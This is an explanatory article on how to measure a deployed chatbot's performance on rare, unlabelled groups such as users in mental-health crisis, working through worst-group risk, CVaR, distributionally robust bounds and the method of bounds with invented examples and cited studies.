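# Evaluating a deployed model on its worst-served users when those users are not labelled

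## How a good average can hide a failing group

A deployed model is a machine-learning system that people already rely on, such as a chatbot, a clinic's triage tool or a credit scorer. Evaluators usually score a sample of its work and report the mean. This works well enough when failures are spread fairly evenly across users, but if they are concentrated in a small group, the mean can look excellent while that group gets a bad or even dangerous product. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers have measures that focus on the worst-served part of a population, but most require knowing in advance who belongs to which group. Nobody has that information for some of the people we would worry about most. The main example here is people who talk to a chatbot during a mental-health crisis.

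The evaluator works from the log, the stored record of conversations between users and the model. Each conversation is given a loss, a score for how badly the model did, which in the simplest version is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. What counts as a failure is a matter of judgement. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the clinicians who rated chatbot responses to distressed users agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time.

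A group is a set of users or conversations that share a condition, whether or not anyone recorded it. Its share, written π, is the fraction of all conversations that come from it. The average risk, e, is the mean loss over all conversations. The worst-group risk is the highest mean loss among the groups under consideration. With one group and everybody else, the average works out as

e = π × (mean loss in the group) + (1 − π) × (mean loss in the rest).

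The average multiplies the group's risk by π, its share of conversations, so a small group has little effect on it. If the group makes up 0.15% of conversations, it would add only 0.15 percentage points to the average risk even if the model failed in all of them. Other averages can hide small groups in the same way. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports that OpenAI put teenagers' average use below 15 minutes a day, and also said that just under 2% of them use the chatbot for more than three hours straight.

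### How small the group is

The best-known figures for users in crisis come from the same OpenAI post of October 2025, in which the company estimated how many of ChatGPT's weekly users and messages show signs of three conditions.

| Signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional reliance on the chatbot | 0.15% | 0.03% |

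ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* converted the user shares into numbers of people: 560,000 with signs of psychosis or mania, 1.2 million with signs of suicidal planning, and 1.2 million with a potentially unhealthy attachment. These numbers can't be added together because some users show more than one kind of sign. OpenAI called this an initial analysis and warned that the estimates "may change materially", partly because small errors in detecting such rare conversations have a large effect on the result.

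The weekly column counts a user if even one of their conversations that week shows a sign. The message column is a share of all messages, so these users' ordinary messages, such as those about recipes and work emails, lower it. OpenAI doesn't report how many messages people with signs of psychosis or mania write. If we guess that they write about as many as anyone else, roughly one in seven of their messages shows a sign. If they write more, the share is smaller.

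Even that rough calculation isn't possible for the suicide row, because its two figures use different definitions. The user figure covers only explicit indicators of planning or intent. The message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal ideation, meaning thoughts of suicide without a plan, yet it is the smaller of the two. The user figure also depends on the period measured, because over a month or a year more people would have at least one such conversation, even if the share of messages stayed the same.

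An evaluator who scores whole conversations needs the share of conversations, which OpenAI did not publish. It most likely lies between the other two.

Newer figures are scarce. Platformer hoped for an update within six months or a year, and OpenAI has written about the subject several times since. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users above 900 million but gives no new crisis shares. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), which announced a feature for alerting a friend or relative, calls serious safety situations "rare" but gives no figure. Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, described its own suicide and self-harm safeguards in December 2025 without estimating how often they are needed. Researchers therefore still cite the old figure of 0.15%, as Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues did in *I Just Don't Want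 to Be a Burden* (November 2026). If that share still held at 900 million users, it would mean 1.35 million people a week, but outsiders can't tell whether it does.

A share measured on one product also doesn't carry over to another. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) audited Ash, a chatbot built for mental-health support by the company where most of them work. Clinicians read 600 random conversations and found suicidal or self-harm content in six, or 1.0%. With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4% to 2.2%, but even the low end is well above OpenAI's figures.

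A looser definition changes the size of the group far more. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reports a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or similar help. Among users with severe psychological distress, almost half had. People in a crisis right now are a tiny part of the large population who bring their mental health to a chatbot, so an average over that population can hide how badly a model serves them.

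Public test sets have the same problem as live traffic. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) examined the collections of queries that researchers use to test health AI and found 73 queries about suicidal ideation (0.39%) and 36 about self-harm (0.19%). Only nine of those 73 came from conversational tests, the format closest to how people use a chatbot. A model could get all nine wrong with little visible effect on its overall score.

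### Two invented models

An example with invented numbers shows how this affects a decision. Crisis conversations make up 0.15% of traffic, a share copied from OpenAI's figure for users. Model A fails in 20% of crisis conversations and 0.10% of all others. Model B fails in 2% of crisis conversations and 0.13% of all others. Over a million conversations, these rates would produce the following failures:

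| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in 1,500 crisis conversations | 300 | 30 |
| Failures in 998,500 other conversations | 999 | 1,298 |
| All failures | 1,299 | 1,328 |
| Average risk | 0.130% | 0.133% |
| Risk in crisis conversations | 20% | 2% |

An evaluator who goes by the average picks Model A, even though it fails people in crisis ten times as often as Model B. Model A has 270 more failures among people in crisis but about 300 fewer among everyone else, so its average failure rate is lower. Model B is better on worst-group risk, with crisis conversations and all others as the two groups, at 2% compared with 20% for Model A.

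The example is contrived, in that the two averages are nearly tied and a slightly larger group would reverse them. Once crisis conversations pass about 0.17% of traffic, Model B also has the lower average. At the 1% that clinicians found on Ash, Model A's average risk would be 0.30% and Model B's 0.15%, and the average would be enough to choose between them. So averages don't always favour the model that fails vulnerable users. But at the smaller share in the example, a tenfold difference in risk for people in crisis affects the average about as much as a difference of 0.03 percentage points for everyone else, so that small difference can decide which model has the better average.

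A second complaint is that the loss gives a botched packing list and a botched reply to a suicidal user the same score of 1, when hardly anyone thinks they are equally bad. Counting each crisis failure as one and a quarter ordinary failures would already put Model B in front, and most people would want a far larger weight than that. That would work, but only if the evaluator knew which conversations were crises, and a real log doesn't include the first two rows of the table. The evaluator sees only the totals, 1,299 against 1,328.

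### What "unlabelled" covers

People say that a group is unlabelled in three rather different situations, and the remedies differ.

Sometimes the evaluator knows which group to look for, and a competent reader could recognise its members from the log. For example, a user may write that they intend to kill themselves. No database field records this, but anyone who opens the conversation can see it. The evaluator lacks the time to read enough conversations to find these users. If the group accounts for 0.15% of conversations, someone opening them at random has to read about 670 for each one from the group. A classifier can do a first pass, but it will make some errors.

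Sometimes the group is just as well known but hard to detect in the log. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes warning signs that are subtle, spread over many messages or mixed in with ordinary talk. They can also be split across separate conversations, so that a later request looks harmless to anyone who hasn't read the earlier one. Stamatis and colleagues found a user who had devised a private code, with shapes and symbols for self-harm and suicidal thoughts and colours for the level of danger. Later messages that used only the code did not trigger the app's safety classifier, although the chatbot itself interpreted them correctly and offered crisis resources.

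Users who are not in distress can also be mistaken for users who are. Anthropic says that users' intentions are often "genuinely ambiguous", and its classifier deliberately flags fiction about suicide along with real distress. Reviewers can't settle cases like these by spending more time reading, because the text may not reveal what the user intended.

The research organisation Transluce found in August 2026 that newer models respond much better to users in obvious crisis but still sometimes struggle with less clear-cut cases, such as roleplay about suicide. If that pattern holds among real users, measuring only the recognisable members of the group will underestimate its failure rate as well as its size.

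Sometimes nobody has thought of the group at all, so an evaluator can't tell a reader or a classifier what to look for. There can be no current example, because naming a group means someone has thought of it, but OpenAI's safety tests come close. The standard tests it ran before each release had long covered suicide and self-harm, but OpenAI did not announce until October 2025 that it would add emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies other than suicide. The company had already studied reliance, but until then its standard tests had no score for those users.

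People in crisis fall into both of the first two situations. Some say they are in crisis and others hide it, and the evaluator can't tell from the log how many are hiding it.

### Why the labels are missing

These users are unlabelled partly because people don't disclose their difficulties. Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed 202 people who had recently struggled with their mental health and had gone to a chatbot for support. Most of them already had professional care. Their most common reason for turning to a chatbot was that they did not want to burden other people. As a result, the people who might have recorded their difficulties don't hear about them.

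NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes how Sophie Rottenberg, at 29, confided suicidal thoughts to a chatbot but hid them from her therapist, parents and best friend before she died. Even if an evaluator had matched her chat log to her therapist's records, they would have found no mention of those thoughts to use as a label.

Other people are guarded with the chatbot too. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a study of people who turned to conversational AI in a crisis, notes that stigma leads some to express distress indirectly through metaphor or to obscure it on purpose. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, the more acute a participant's condition was, the less they wanted the chatbot to escalate to crisis services. Some of them probably choose their words to avoid escalation, though the survey doesn't establish that.

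A crisis is also temporary. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* defines it as a moment when distress overwhelms a person's capacity to cope. A sign-up form can record age or home country and stay roughly accurate for a while, but it can't track crises, because the same user may be in crisis on Tuesday night and not on Friday. Any label therefore needs a time attached, and a person or an automated system has to apply it during the conversation or reconstruct it afterwards.

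Mental health data are sensitive, and the law often restricts their use. Stamatis and colleagues could sample only users who had opted in to sharing their data for research, who may well differ from those who hadn't, and they kept the transcripts private. A company that does create something like a label may not keep it. ChatGPT now writes short "safety summaries" about earlier signs of serious risk. OpenAI limits these to rare, high-risk situations and stores them only for a limited time, so an evaluator working months later may find the conversation in the log but not the summary.

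## Choosing a measure of worst-case risk

Measures of worst-case risk differ in how much an evaluator must know about the groups beforehand. The most familiar measure requires a list of groups and a group label on every conversation. Others require only a minimum group size, or a limit on how much a group's conversations may differ from the rest. The measured risk tends to be higher when the evaluator knows less, because the measure has to allow for badly served groups that may not exist.

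### Groups that someone has named

When users' groups are labelled, an evaluator can compute worst-group risk directly as the highest mean loss among the groups. Group distributionally robust optimisation, a training method that Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) tested in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, minimises this maximum. "Distributionally robust" means judged by the worst case over a stated set of data distributions, in this case every possible mixture of the named groups. A mixture's mean loss is a weighted average of the groups' mean losses, so it cannot exceed the mean loss of the worst group. The evaluator therefore only needs to compare the groups' mean losses to find the worst case over all mixtures.

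In the bird data, waterbirds mostly appear against water and landbirds against land. The two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups. A conventionally trained model classified 97.3% of the test images correctly, but only 60.0% in its worst group. Calculating the worst-group figure requires a label for the background of each photograph. The equivalent label in a chatbot log would record which users were in crisis.

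The maximum risk across groups can mislead even when every group label is known. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, compared prompts for tasks such as detecting toxic comments in six languages. One prompt raised accuracy in Amharic, initially the worst language, by 6.1 percentage points, but the worst-group score rose by only 2.4 points because German had become the lowest. On another task, they randomly regrouped the same test examples into ten groups, and the number of prompts with a statistically significant gain fell from 17 to none, although the model's answers hadn't changed. The new groups were smaller, which made each group's score noisier and the minimum score noisier still.

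Marchenko and Somov also average over the worst quarter of groups, which is a steadier alternative. Williamson and Menon (2019), in *Fairness risk measures*, had already proposed treating the groups' risks as a distribution and summarising its high-risk tail, as investors do with losses. This helps when there are many named groups, but it doesn't help with groups that haven't been named.

### Any group above a minimum size

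Worst-subpopulation risk, W, does away with the list. The evaluator picks a fraction α, and W is the highest mean loss over all subpopulations that make up at least that fraction of the data. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, define a subpopulation as one component of a mixture. If P is the distribution of all conversations, then Q qualifies when

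P = aQ + (1 − a)Q′ for some a ≥ α,

where Q′ is whatever remains. Writing L for the loss of a conversation and E_Q for the mean over Q,

W = sup E_Q[L] over all Q that qualify.

The supremum, "sup", is the highest value that these means reach or approach. It equals W, the mean loss over the fraction α of conversations with the highest losses. At α = 100%, W is the average risk, and as α shrinks, W rises towards the single worst loss.

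W appeals to people without labels because it bounds the risk of every group that is large enough. Suppose a group G has share π, and π is at least α. The whole log is then a mixture of G and everyone else, R:

P = πG + (1 − π)R.

This is the form in the definition, with a = π, so G is one of the subpopulations that W covers, and its mean loss can't exceed W. The proof uses only the group's size, so it holds for every group of that size, including groups that nobody has named or thought of.

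Searching every possible subpopulation sounds hopeless, but there is a shortcut, which goes back to a paper on investment portfolios by Rockafellar and Uryasev, *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*. Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, is the usual name for the mean of the worst tail. The shortcut is the dual formula

W = min over η of { η + (1/α) × E[(L − η)₊] },

where η is a threshold and (L − η)₊ is the amount by which a loss exceeds it, or zero if it doesn't.

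This works because, for any η, each loss is at most η plus its excess over η. Even if a subpopulation with a share of at least α contains all of the excess in the data, its mean excess is at most 1/α times the overall mean excess. Its mean loss is therefore at most η + (1/α) × E[(L − η)₊]. This bound holds for every η, and its lowest value is W, which it reaches when η is the loss at the boundary of the worst α share.

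### Ten conversations worked by hand

If losses are pass/fail, W depends only on the average loss, so this example uses graded losses, from 0 for a good response to 1 for the worst possible. The ten conversations are assumed to be the whole population.

| Conversation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's age on file | <25 | <25 | <25 | <25 | 25+ | 25+ | 25+ | 25+ | 25+ | 25+ |
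| Loss | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 |

The losses add up to 2.0, so the mean is 0.20. The younger users have a mean loss of 1.2/4 = 0.30 and the older ones 0.8/6 = 0.13, so the named-group maximum is 0.30. W at α = 20% is the mean loss of the worst two conversations, (0.9 + 0.6)/2 = 0.75. The dual formula gives the same value with η = 0.2. Two losses exceed η, by 0.7 and 0.4, so the mean excess over all ten conversations is 0.11, and 0.2 + 0.11/0.2 = 0.75. Setting η = 0.1 instead gives 0.80, a valid but higher ceiling.

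Suppose that the users in conversations 3 and 9 were in crisis and the log doesn't show it. Their mean loss is (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.50. The comparison by age doesn't reveal this, because each age group contains one of these users. W is an upper bound on their mean loss, but a loose one, because the worst two conversations are not the two crisis conversations. The bound is tighter when members of a group have similar losses that differ sharply from everyone else's, but it can be far above the group's true risk if the model serves some members well and others terribly.

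Here, any conversation can belong to any subpopulation, which gives the most cautious version of the measure. Li and colleagues form subpopulations only from recorded features, such as age or prompt length, which makes the measure less cautious but adds an estimation problem.

### A distance instead of a size

An evaluator who doesn't want to commit to a minimum group size can instead take the worst case over a ball, meaning all distributions within a set distance of the observed data, as Duchi and Namkoong (2018) do in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*. The chi-square divergence, a common choice of distance, is the mean over the log of (r − 1)², where r is the ratio of a conversation's frequency under the new distribution to its frequency in the log. The radius of the ball limits how much weight the worst case can put on the bad conversations.

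The worst-case risk over such a ball also bounds the risk of unnamed groups. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) gives (1/α − 1)² as a sufficient radius for a group with share α, but this is far larger than necessary for small groups. A conversation can be at most 1/α times as frequent within the group as in the whole log, so the mean square of this ratio is at most 1/α, and a radius of 1/α − 1 is enough. For a group with a share of 0.15%, the radius is then 666 instead of about 443,000.

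For the ten conversations at α = 20%, the smaller radius is 4, and the worst case over the ball is 0.77, just above W. The radius from Hashimoto and colleagues is 16. That ball is large enough to include a distribution with all its weight on conversation 3, so the worst case is 0.90, the highest loss in the data. Sagawa and colleagues chose named groups partly to avoid such pessimism about implausible distributions.

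The ball of radius 1/α − 1 contains every subpopulation that W covers, so its worst case is at least W. It needs no sharp cut-off in size, which can suit someone training a model against vague future shifts. But Duchi and Namkoong call the right choice of ball an open question and offer rules of thumb, such as tuning the radius on a small dataset from a group known to fare badly. Most readers of an evaluation also won't know what a radius of 4 means. A statement like "No group above 5% of traffic has a mean loss over 0.2" is much easier to argue about, so W looks like the better measure for reporting.

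### How small should α be?

If W is meant to cover people in crisis, α can't be larger than their share of conversations. Judging by OpenAI's figures, this share is probably between 0.05% and 0.15%, so the safe choice is 0.05%. In a log of a million conversations, W is then the mean loss of the worst 500.

Without an estimate like that, Li and colleagues suggest using a proxy group. They use data on warfarin, a blood thinner whose dose depends on the patient, and want good predictions for patients aged 50 or over of every race. The smallest of these groups makes up 5% of the data, so they set α to 5%. That value would be too high for a chatbot's users in crisis, who are at least 33 times rarer. When losses can't be negative, a group with a share π below α can have a mean loss of up to α/π times W. Even if W is only 0.01 at α = 5%, a group with a share of 0.15% could therefore have a mean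 loss of 0.33.

A very small α also has drawbacks, because W then depends on a handful of conversations, and some of those are probably included because a rater was too harsh. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that no single α suits every application: medical advice calls for a small one, while in creative writing too much caution makes the model less useful.

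An evaluator who can't settle on a group size can instead fix the highest acceptable loss. Li and colleagues then find the smallest α at which W stays within that limit, and use it as a certificate that every group of at least that size has an acceptable mean loss. The larger this α is, the larger the part of the population that might be badly served.

Suppose the limit on mean loss in the ten conversations is 0.5. W is 0.57 for the worst three conversations and 0.45 for the worst four, and it reaches 0.5 at α = 35% if a fraction of the fourth is counted. The certificate therefore covers only groups of at least 35%, which is a weak guarantee. It doesn't cover the two users in crisis, who make up 20%, even though their mean loss of 0.50 is just within the limit. A group can therefore be served acceptably without being certified. An evaluator who has only a sample of the population also has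 to add a margin for sampling error.

### What to score, and for whom

All of these measures are calculated from the loss, so their results are only as good as the loss scores. W averages losses, so the distances between grades matter as well as their order. If a cold reply to a suicidal user scores 0.5 and dangerous advice scores 1, two cold replies count as much as one piece of dangerous advice. Many people would reject that weighting, and they should change the scores before computing any of the measures. The loss also has to cover unhelpfulness, because a chatbot that refuses to discuss suicide says nothing harmful but may leave a user without support in a crisis.

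The evaluator must also decide whether to measure losses per message, per conversation or per user. The bound applies only to group shares measured in the same unit. If α is set to 0.15% of conversations, the bound doesn't cover a group that makes up 0.15% of users if its members have fewer conversations than average.

Single messages are easy to score, but they are a poor unit for crises, because a reply that looks harmless by itself can be terrible after what the user wrote ten messages earlier. Users are the natural unit for harm that builds up over weeks, such as emotional reliance, but scoring them requires combining each user's conversations into one loss. A user with one disastrous conversation and 19 good ones has a mean loss of 0.05 and a maximum of 1. The mean hides the disaster, while the maximum makes heavy users look worse served because they have had more chances to meet a failure.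 For people in crisis, the conversation seems the best compromise, since crises come and go. Where warning signs are split across conversations, the rater also needs to see the earlier conversations.

A language model can, by chance, answer the same message well on one attempt and badly on the next. Liu and colleagues define the tail as the worst responses to a single prompt, and do not compare users. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) shows that harmful responses can be rare for a given prompt but still occur at the scale of a deployed product, and argues for measuring the tails of both inputs and outputs. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) defines the tail by the model, the score and a stated distribution of prompts together. A log usually holds one response to each message, so its worst conversations come both from users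 the model tends to serve badly and from users who got a bad response by chance.

### A tail made of prompts

*SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) applied CVaR to eleven language models, all released in 2025 or earlier, using the same 901 socially sensitive prompts for each. Three language models, including two of the eleven being tested, judged the responses for bias, fairness, ethics and reliability as a source of knowledge. *SHARP* combined these judgements into one harm score between 0 and 1, then put it on a logarithmic scale to spread out the values near 1. Its main measure is the mean over the worst 5% of prompts, about 45 of them, which is W at α = 5%.

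| Model | Mean, log scale | Worst 5%, log scale | Worst 5%, 0–1 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1.689 | 0.772 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.782 | 0.965 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.499 | 0.962 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.560 | 3.868 | 0.971 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.589 | 3.895 | 0.967 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.397 | 0.998 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a slightly better mean than Gemini 1.5 Pro but a worse tail. People want a tail measure because of reversals like this, but this pair is the only one that swaps when all eleven models are ranked by their tails instead of their means. Wherever the tails differ twofold in the published results, the averages differ nearly threefold or more. This contradicts the paper's abstract, which describes more than twofold differences in tail risk between models with similar averages. On these prompts, the mean would have led to almost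 the same choices.

The last two columns show that the scale of the loss can change which model looks better. Gemini 2.5 Pro has a slightly better tail than Qwen3-235B on the logarithmic scale and a slightly worse one on the 0–1 scale, although both columns come from the same judgements. The differences are small and may be noise. Still, Abhishek and colleagues describe their scores as meaningful mainly in their order, and averaging scores assumes that the distances between them are meaningful too.

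SHARP's tail consists of prompts. Nobody knows how many users would send each of the 901 prompts, so the worst 5% of prompts can't be read as the worst-served 5% of users. The bound on unnamed groups still holds, but only for groups of prompts that make up at least 5% of this collection. Abhishek and colleagues state that they offer no guarantee about populations. Their prompts are single-turn and mostly English, and they warn that a low score may reflect refusals. An evaluator could apply the same arithmetic to a sample of real conversations, and the tail would then at least come from actual use.

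### Is it right to judge by the worst-off?

Both Hashimoto and colleagues and Li and colleagues appeal to the philosopher John Rawls, whose difference principle judges a society's institutions by how well they serve the least advantaged. Rawls imagined people choosing those institutions without knowing what position they would hold, and argued that they would guard against the worst one. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) warns that the machine-learning versions often differ from Rawls's own principle, and the quality of chatbot replies is very different from the basic structure of a society. Hashimoto and colleagues also have a more practical argument. Badly served users tend to leave and stop contributing data, so the average can improve because it no longer includes them.

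Judging a model by its worst-off group is different from demanding equality between groups. If equal mean loss in every group counts as perfect fairness, Model A, which fails only in crisis conversations and in 20% of those, could become perfectly fair by failing in 20% of all other conversations too. Critics call this levelling down, and *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) discusses when, if ever, it could be justified. Worst-group risk neither rewards nor penalises levelling down, because both versions of Model A score 20%.

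A weakness of judging systems only by their worst result is that many can tie. *Pessimistic Evaluation* (2024) reports that 83% of the systems submitted to one search-engine competition were tied on this measure. The remedy it describes, leximin, breaks ties by comparing the second-worst result, then the third-worst, and so on.

Breaking ties doesn't answer the economist John Harsanyi's objection that the difference principle gives the worst-off absolute priority, however little they gain and however much everyone else loses. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), he imagined two patients with pneumonia and enough antibiotic to treat only one. The first is otherwise healthy. The second has terminal cancer and would gain a few months of life. The difference principle gives the drug to the cancer patient, who is worse off, even though the healthy patient would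 gain far more.

The running example can produce the same result. A variant of Model B might fail in 1.9% of crisis conversations instead of 2%, and in 1.13% of others instead of 0.13%. The variant has the lower worst-group risk, but over a million conversations it would prevent one or two crisis failures and cause nearly 10,000 other failures. Hardly anyone would choose it. Harsanyi argued that people in Rawls's original position should maximise their expected welfare, which leads back to minimising an average loss, with each harm weighted by its severity. That is a good argument for choosing the weights carefully, although applying them still requires recognising a crisis in the log.

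A sensible compromise is to set a limit on worst-case risk instead of minimising it. Abhishek and colleagues similarly recommend excluding every model whose tail risk exceeds a stated tolerance, then choosing among the rest on other grounds. With a limit of 5% on crisis failures, we would exclude Model A, keep Model B and its variant, and choose Model B because its average is better. Without labels, the evaluator would have to apply the limit to W, and might then reject a model that serves every real group well.

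## What unlabelled logs can and cannot establish

A limit on worst-case risk is only useful if a good model can meet it. If any set of conversations may count as a group, no imperfect model can meet the limit, because the conversations it failed form a group in which its risk is 1. Krishnaswamy, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Fair for All*, quote an earlier paper's objection that "any imperfect classifier could be accused of being unfair" to the people it misclassifies. Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, call the problem of worst-group accuracy theoretically unsolvable without any group labels for the same reason.

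With pass/fail losses, worst-subpopulation risk, W, depends only on the average loss once we fix the minimum group size, α. If there are too few failures to form a group of that size, we can add successful conversations until the group is large enough.

### How W collapses

Take a log of N conversations, of which eN are failures. A subpopulation with share α contains αN conversations. If there are at least αN failures, the worst subpopulation consists entirely of failures and W is 1. If there are fewer, the worst subpopulation contains all eN failures and some passes, so its mean loss is eN/αN. A larger subpopulation would only add more passes. Therefore

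W = min(1, e/α).

Zhai, Dan and colleagues prove this formula for classifiers in *Boosted CVaR Classification* (2021) and call it "a very pessimistic result", because it means the model with the best average also has the best W.

For Models A and B, α = 0.15% means 1,500 conversations in a million. Model A has 1,299 failures, so its W is 0.87, and Model B has 1,328, so its W is 0.89. Their true crisis risks are 0.20 and 0.02. W is far too high for both models and also ranks them in the wrong order, because dividing two averages by the same α can't change which is larger. At α = 0.05%, the safe choice for covering people in crisis, W is 1 for both models.

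Replacing the minimum group size with a maximum distance between distributions doesn't help. In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) proved that the worst case over a ball of distributions also ranks models exactly as the average does, until the worst case reaches 1. With a chi-square radius of 666, which covers groups of 0.15%, the worst case is 0.93 for Model A and 0.94 for Model B.

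The formula does give useful guarantees for large groups. At α = 10%, W is 1.3% for both models, so no group with a tenth or more of the conversations has a failure rate above 1.3%, even if nobody has identified that group. But if we want W to stay within 5%, the limit on crisis failures used earlier, the smallest groups we can cover have a share of 2.6% for Model A and 2.7% for Model B. Covering groups of 0.15% would require a model to fail in at most 75 conversations per million. Model B has almost 18 times as many failures, although it comfortably meets the limit for people in crisis.

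Graded losses avoid the exact collapse because W then depends on how bad the worst conversations are as well as how many there are. Randomness in the model can also avoid it. Zhai and colleagues imagine five classifiers, each 90% accurate, whose mistakes never overlap. Each has a W of 1 at α = 10%. A system that picks one of the five at random is still 90% accurate, but no case has more than a 20% chance of a wrong answer, so its W is 0.2.

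This matters for chatbots, whose replies vary by chance. An evaluator could run each logged message through the model many times and use the share of bad replies as the loss. If every crisis conversation had a 20% chance of failure under Model A and every other conversation had a 0.10% chance, W at α = 0.15% would be 0.20, the correct value. If the model instead always fails in the same 1,299 conversations, repeated runs give the same zeros and ones, and W is still 0.87. Replaying also works for only one reply at a time, because the user's next message was a response to the original reply.

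### The range that the average allows

Suppose we know the average risk e and the group's share π, but not which conversations belong to the group. Write g for the group's risk and r for everyone else's. Rearranging the earlier formula for the average gives

g = (e − (1 − π)r)/π.

All we know about r is that it lies between 0 and 1. The group's risk is highest when nobody else has any failures (r = 0) and lowest when everybody else fails (r = 1). Since g must also lie between 0 and 1, its range is

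max(0, (e − 1 + π)/π) ≤ g ≤ min(1, e/π).

The upper end is the collapsed W at α = π. W is therefore a correct measure of the worst case for a group of this size, in which the group has as many of the failures as possible. For people in crisis, the range is 0 to 0.87 under Model A and 0 to 0.89 under Model B.

Social scientists have used this calculation since 1953 under the name "method of bounds", for example to study how a party's supporters behave when the data cover only whole districts. The bounds are sharp, meaning that every value between them is compatible with the data. With graded losses, the sharp upper bound is the mean loss over the worst π share of conversations, and the sharp lower bound is the mean loss over the best π share. *Estimating the Intensive Margin Effect in Panel Data Settings* (2025) restates this result, which comes from Horowitz and Manski. In the earlier table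 of ten conversations, a group of two could have had a mean loss anywhere from 0 to 0.75.

The lower bound on the group's failure rate rises above zero only if total failures outnumber the conversations outside the group. For a group as rare as people in crisis, the average failure rate would have to exceed 99.85%. So we can't determine from the average and the group's share alone whether a decent model serves these users well or badly.

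Assumptions can narrow the range. *Monotone Ecological Inference* (Elzayn, Goldin and colleagues, 2025) estimated Covid-19 vaccination rates by party from county-level data. It assumed that local conditions reinforce whatever difference exists between the parties within a county, and separate records for about a million people supported this assumption. Under this assumption, the estimated vaccination rate was 0.61 to 0.81 for Democrats and 0.33 to 0.56 for Republicans. The range for the difference between the parties was about 67% narrower than with the method of bounds.

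Both parties are large, though, and their shares vary a lot between counties. A similar assumption narrows the range much less for a rare group. It seems reasonable to assume that Model A fails people in crisis at least as often as everyone else, but this only raises the lower end of its range from 0% to 0.13% and leaves the upper end at 87%.

Estimating everyone else's failure rate and subtracting requires a very precise estimate. Model A's true failure rate for other conversations is 0.10%, and with that value the formula gives a crisis risk of 20%. An estimate of 0.11% would give 13%, and 0.09% would give 27%, because dividing by such a small π multiplies any error several hundredfold.

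### Two worlds with the same log

A bigger log would not by itself show how well a model serves users in crisis if the text doesn't reveal who they are. Suppose Model A has the same million conversations, word for word, with the same losses, in two worlds that differ only in which users were in crisis. The average loss for users in crisis could differ between the two worlds, and we could not tell from the log which world we were in.

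| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in 1,500 crisis conversations | 300 | 3 |
| Failures in 998,500 other conversations | 999 | 1,296 |
| All failures | 1,299 | 1,299 |
| Risk in crisis conversations | 20% | 0.2% |

Any calculation on the log gives the same answer in both worlds, so it must be wrong in at least one of them. If Model B's crisis risk is 2% in both worlds, the right choice for people in crisis is Model B in World 1 and Model A in World 2.

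Collecting more conversations of the same kind reduces sampling error, but that is a separate problem. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, distinguishes what we could learn if we knew the whole distribution of the data from what we can infer from a finite sample. With a million conversations, the upper end of Model A's range is uncertain, at 95% confidence, from about 0.82 to 0.91. With a hundred million, the uncertainty shrinks to between 0.86 and 0.87. The lower end stays at 0, and the range is as wide as before. (At a million conversations, the gap of 29 failures between Models A and B is also well within chance, so even the wrong ranking isn't reliable.)

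The two worlds are an extreme case, because some users say that they are in crisis. If 300 of the failed conversations in World 1 contained explicit statements of suicidal intent, someone reading the logs would find them, but that person would be adding group labels. The argument still applies in full to users who hide their distress, and to an evaluator who looks only at the losses.

### Limits on what any method can promise

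The same obstacle arises when training models. Krishnaswamy and colleagues studied what accuracy a classifier can guarantee on every possible group that at least one available classifier would get entirely right. They proved that, in the worst case, the best possible guarantee is an accuracy equal to the group's share of the data.

The proof needs only two classifiers, each right exactly where the other is wrong. If the first is right on 30% of cases and the second on the remaining 70%, a system that picks between them at random, choosing the first with probability p, has an accuracy of p on the smaller group and 1 − p on the larger one. For its accuracy on each group to exceed that group's share of cases, p would have to be above 0.3 and 1 − p above 0.7, which is impossible because the second condition requires p to be below 0.3.

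Krishnaswamy and colleagues also constructed a classifier that meets this guarantee. It maximises the sum, over all cases, of the logarithm of the chance of a correct answer, which heavily penalises leaving any case with almost no chance of a correct answer. For a group with a share of 0.15%, however, the guaranteed accuracy is 0.15%, which is worthless. Actual accuracy in their experiments was far above the bound, and they give a three-case example in which tossing a coin between two classifiers beats the bound for every group it applies to. The theorem rules out a better guarantee that would hold whatever classifiers are available.

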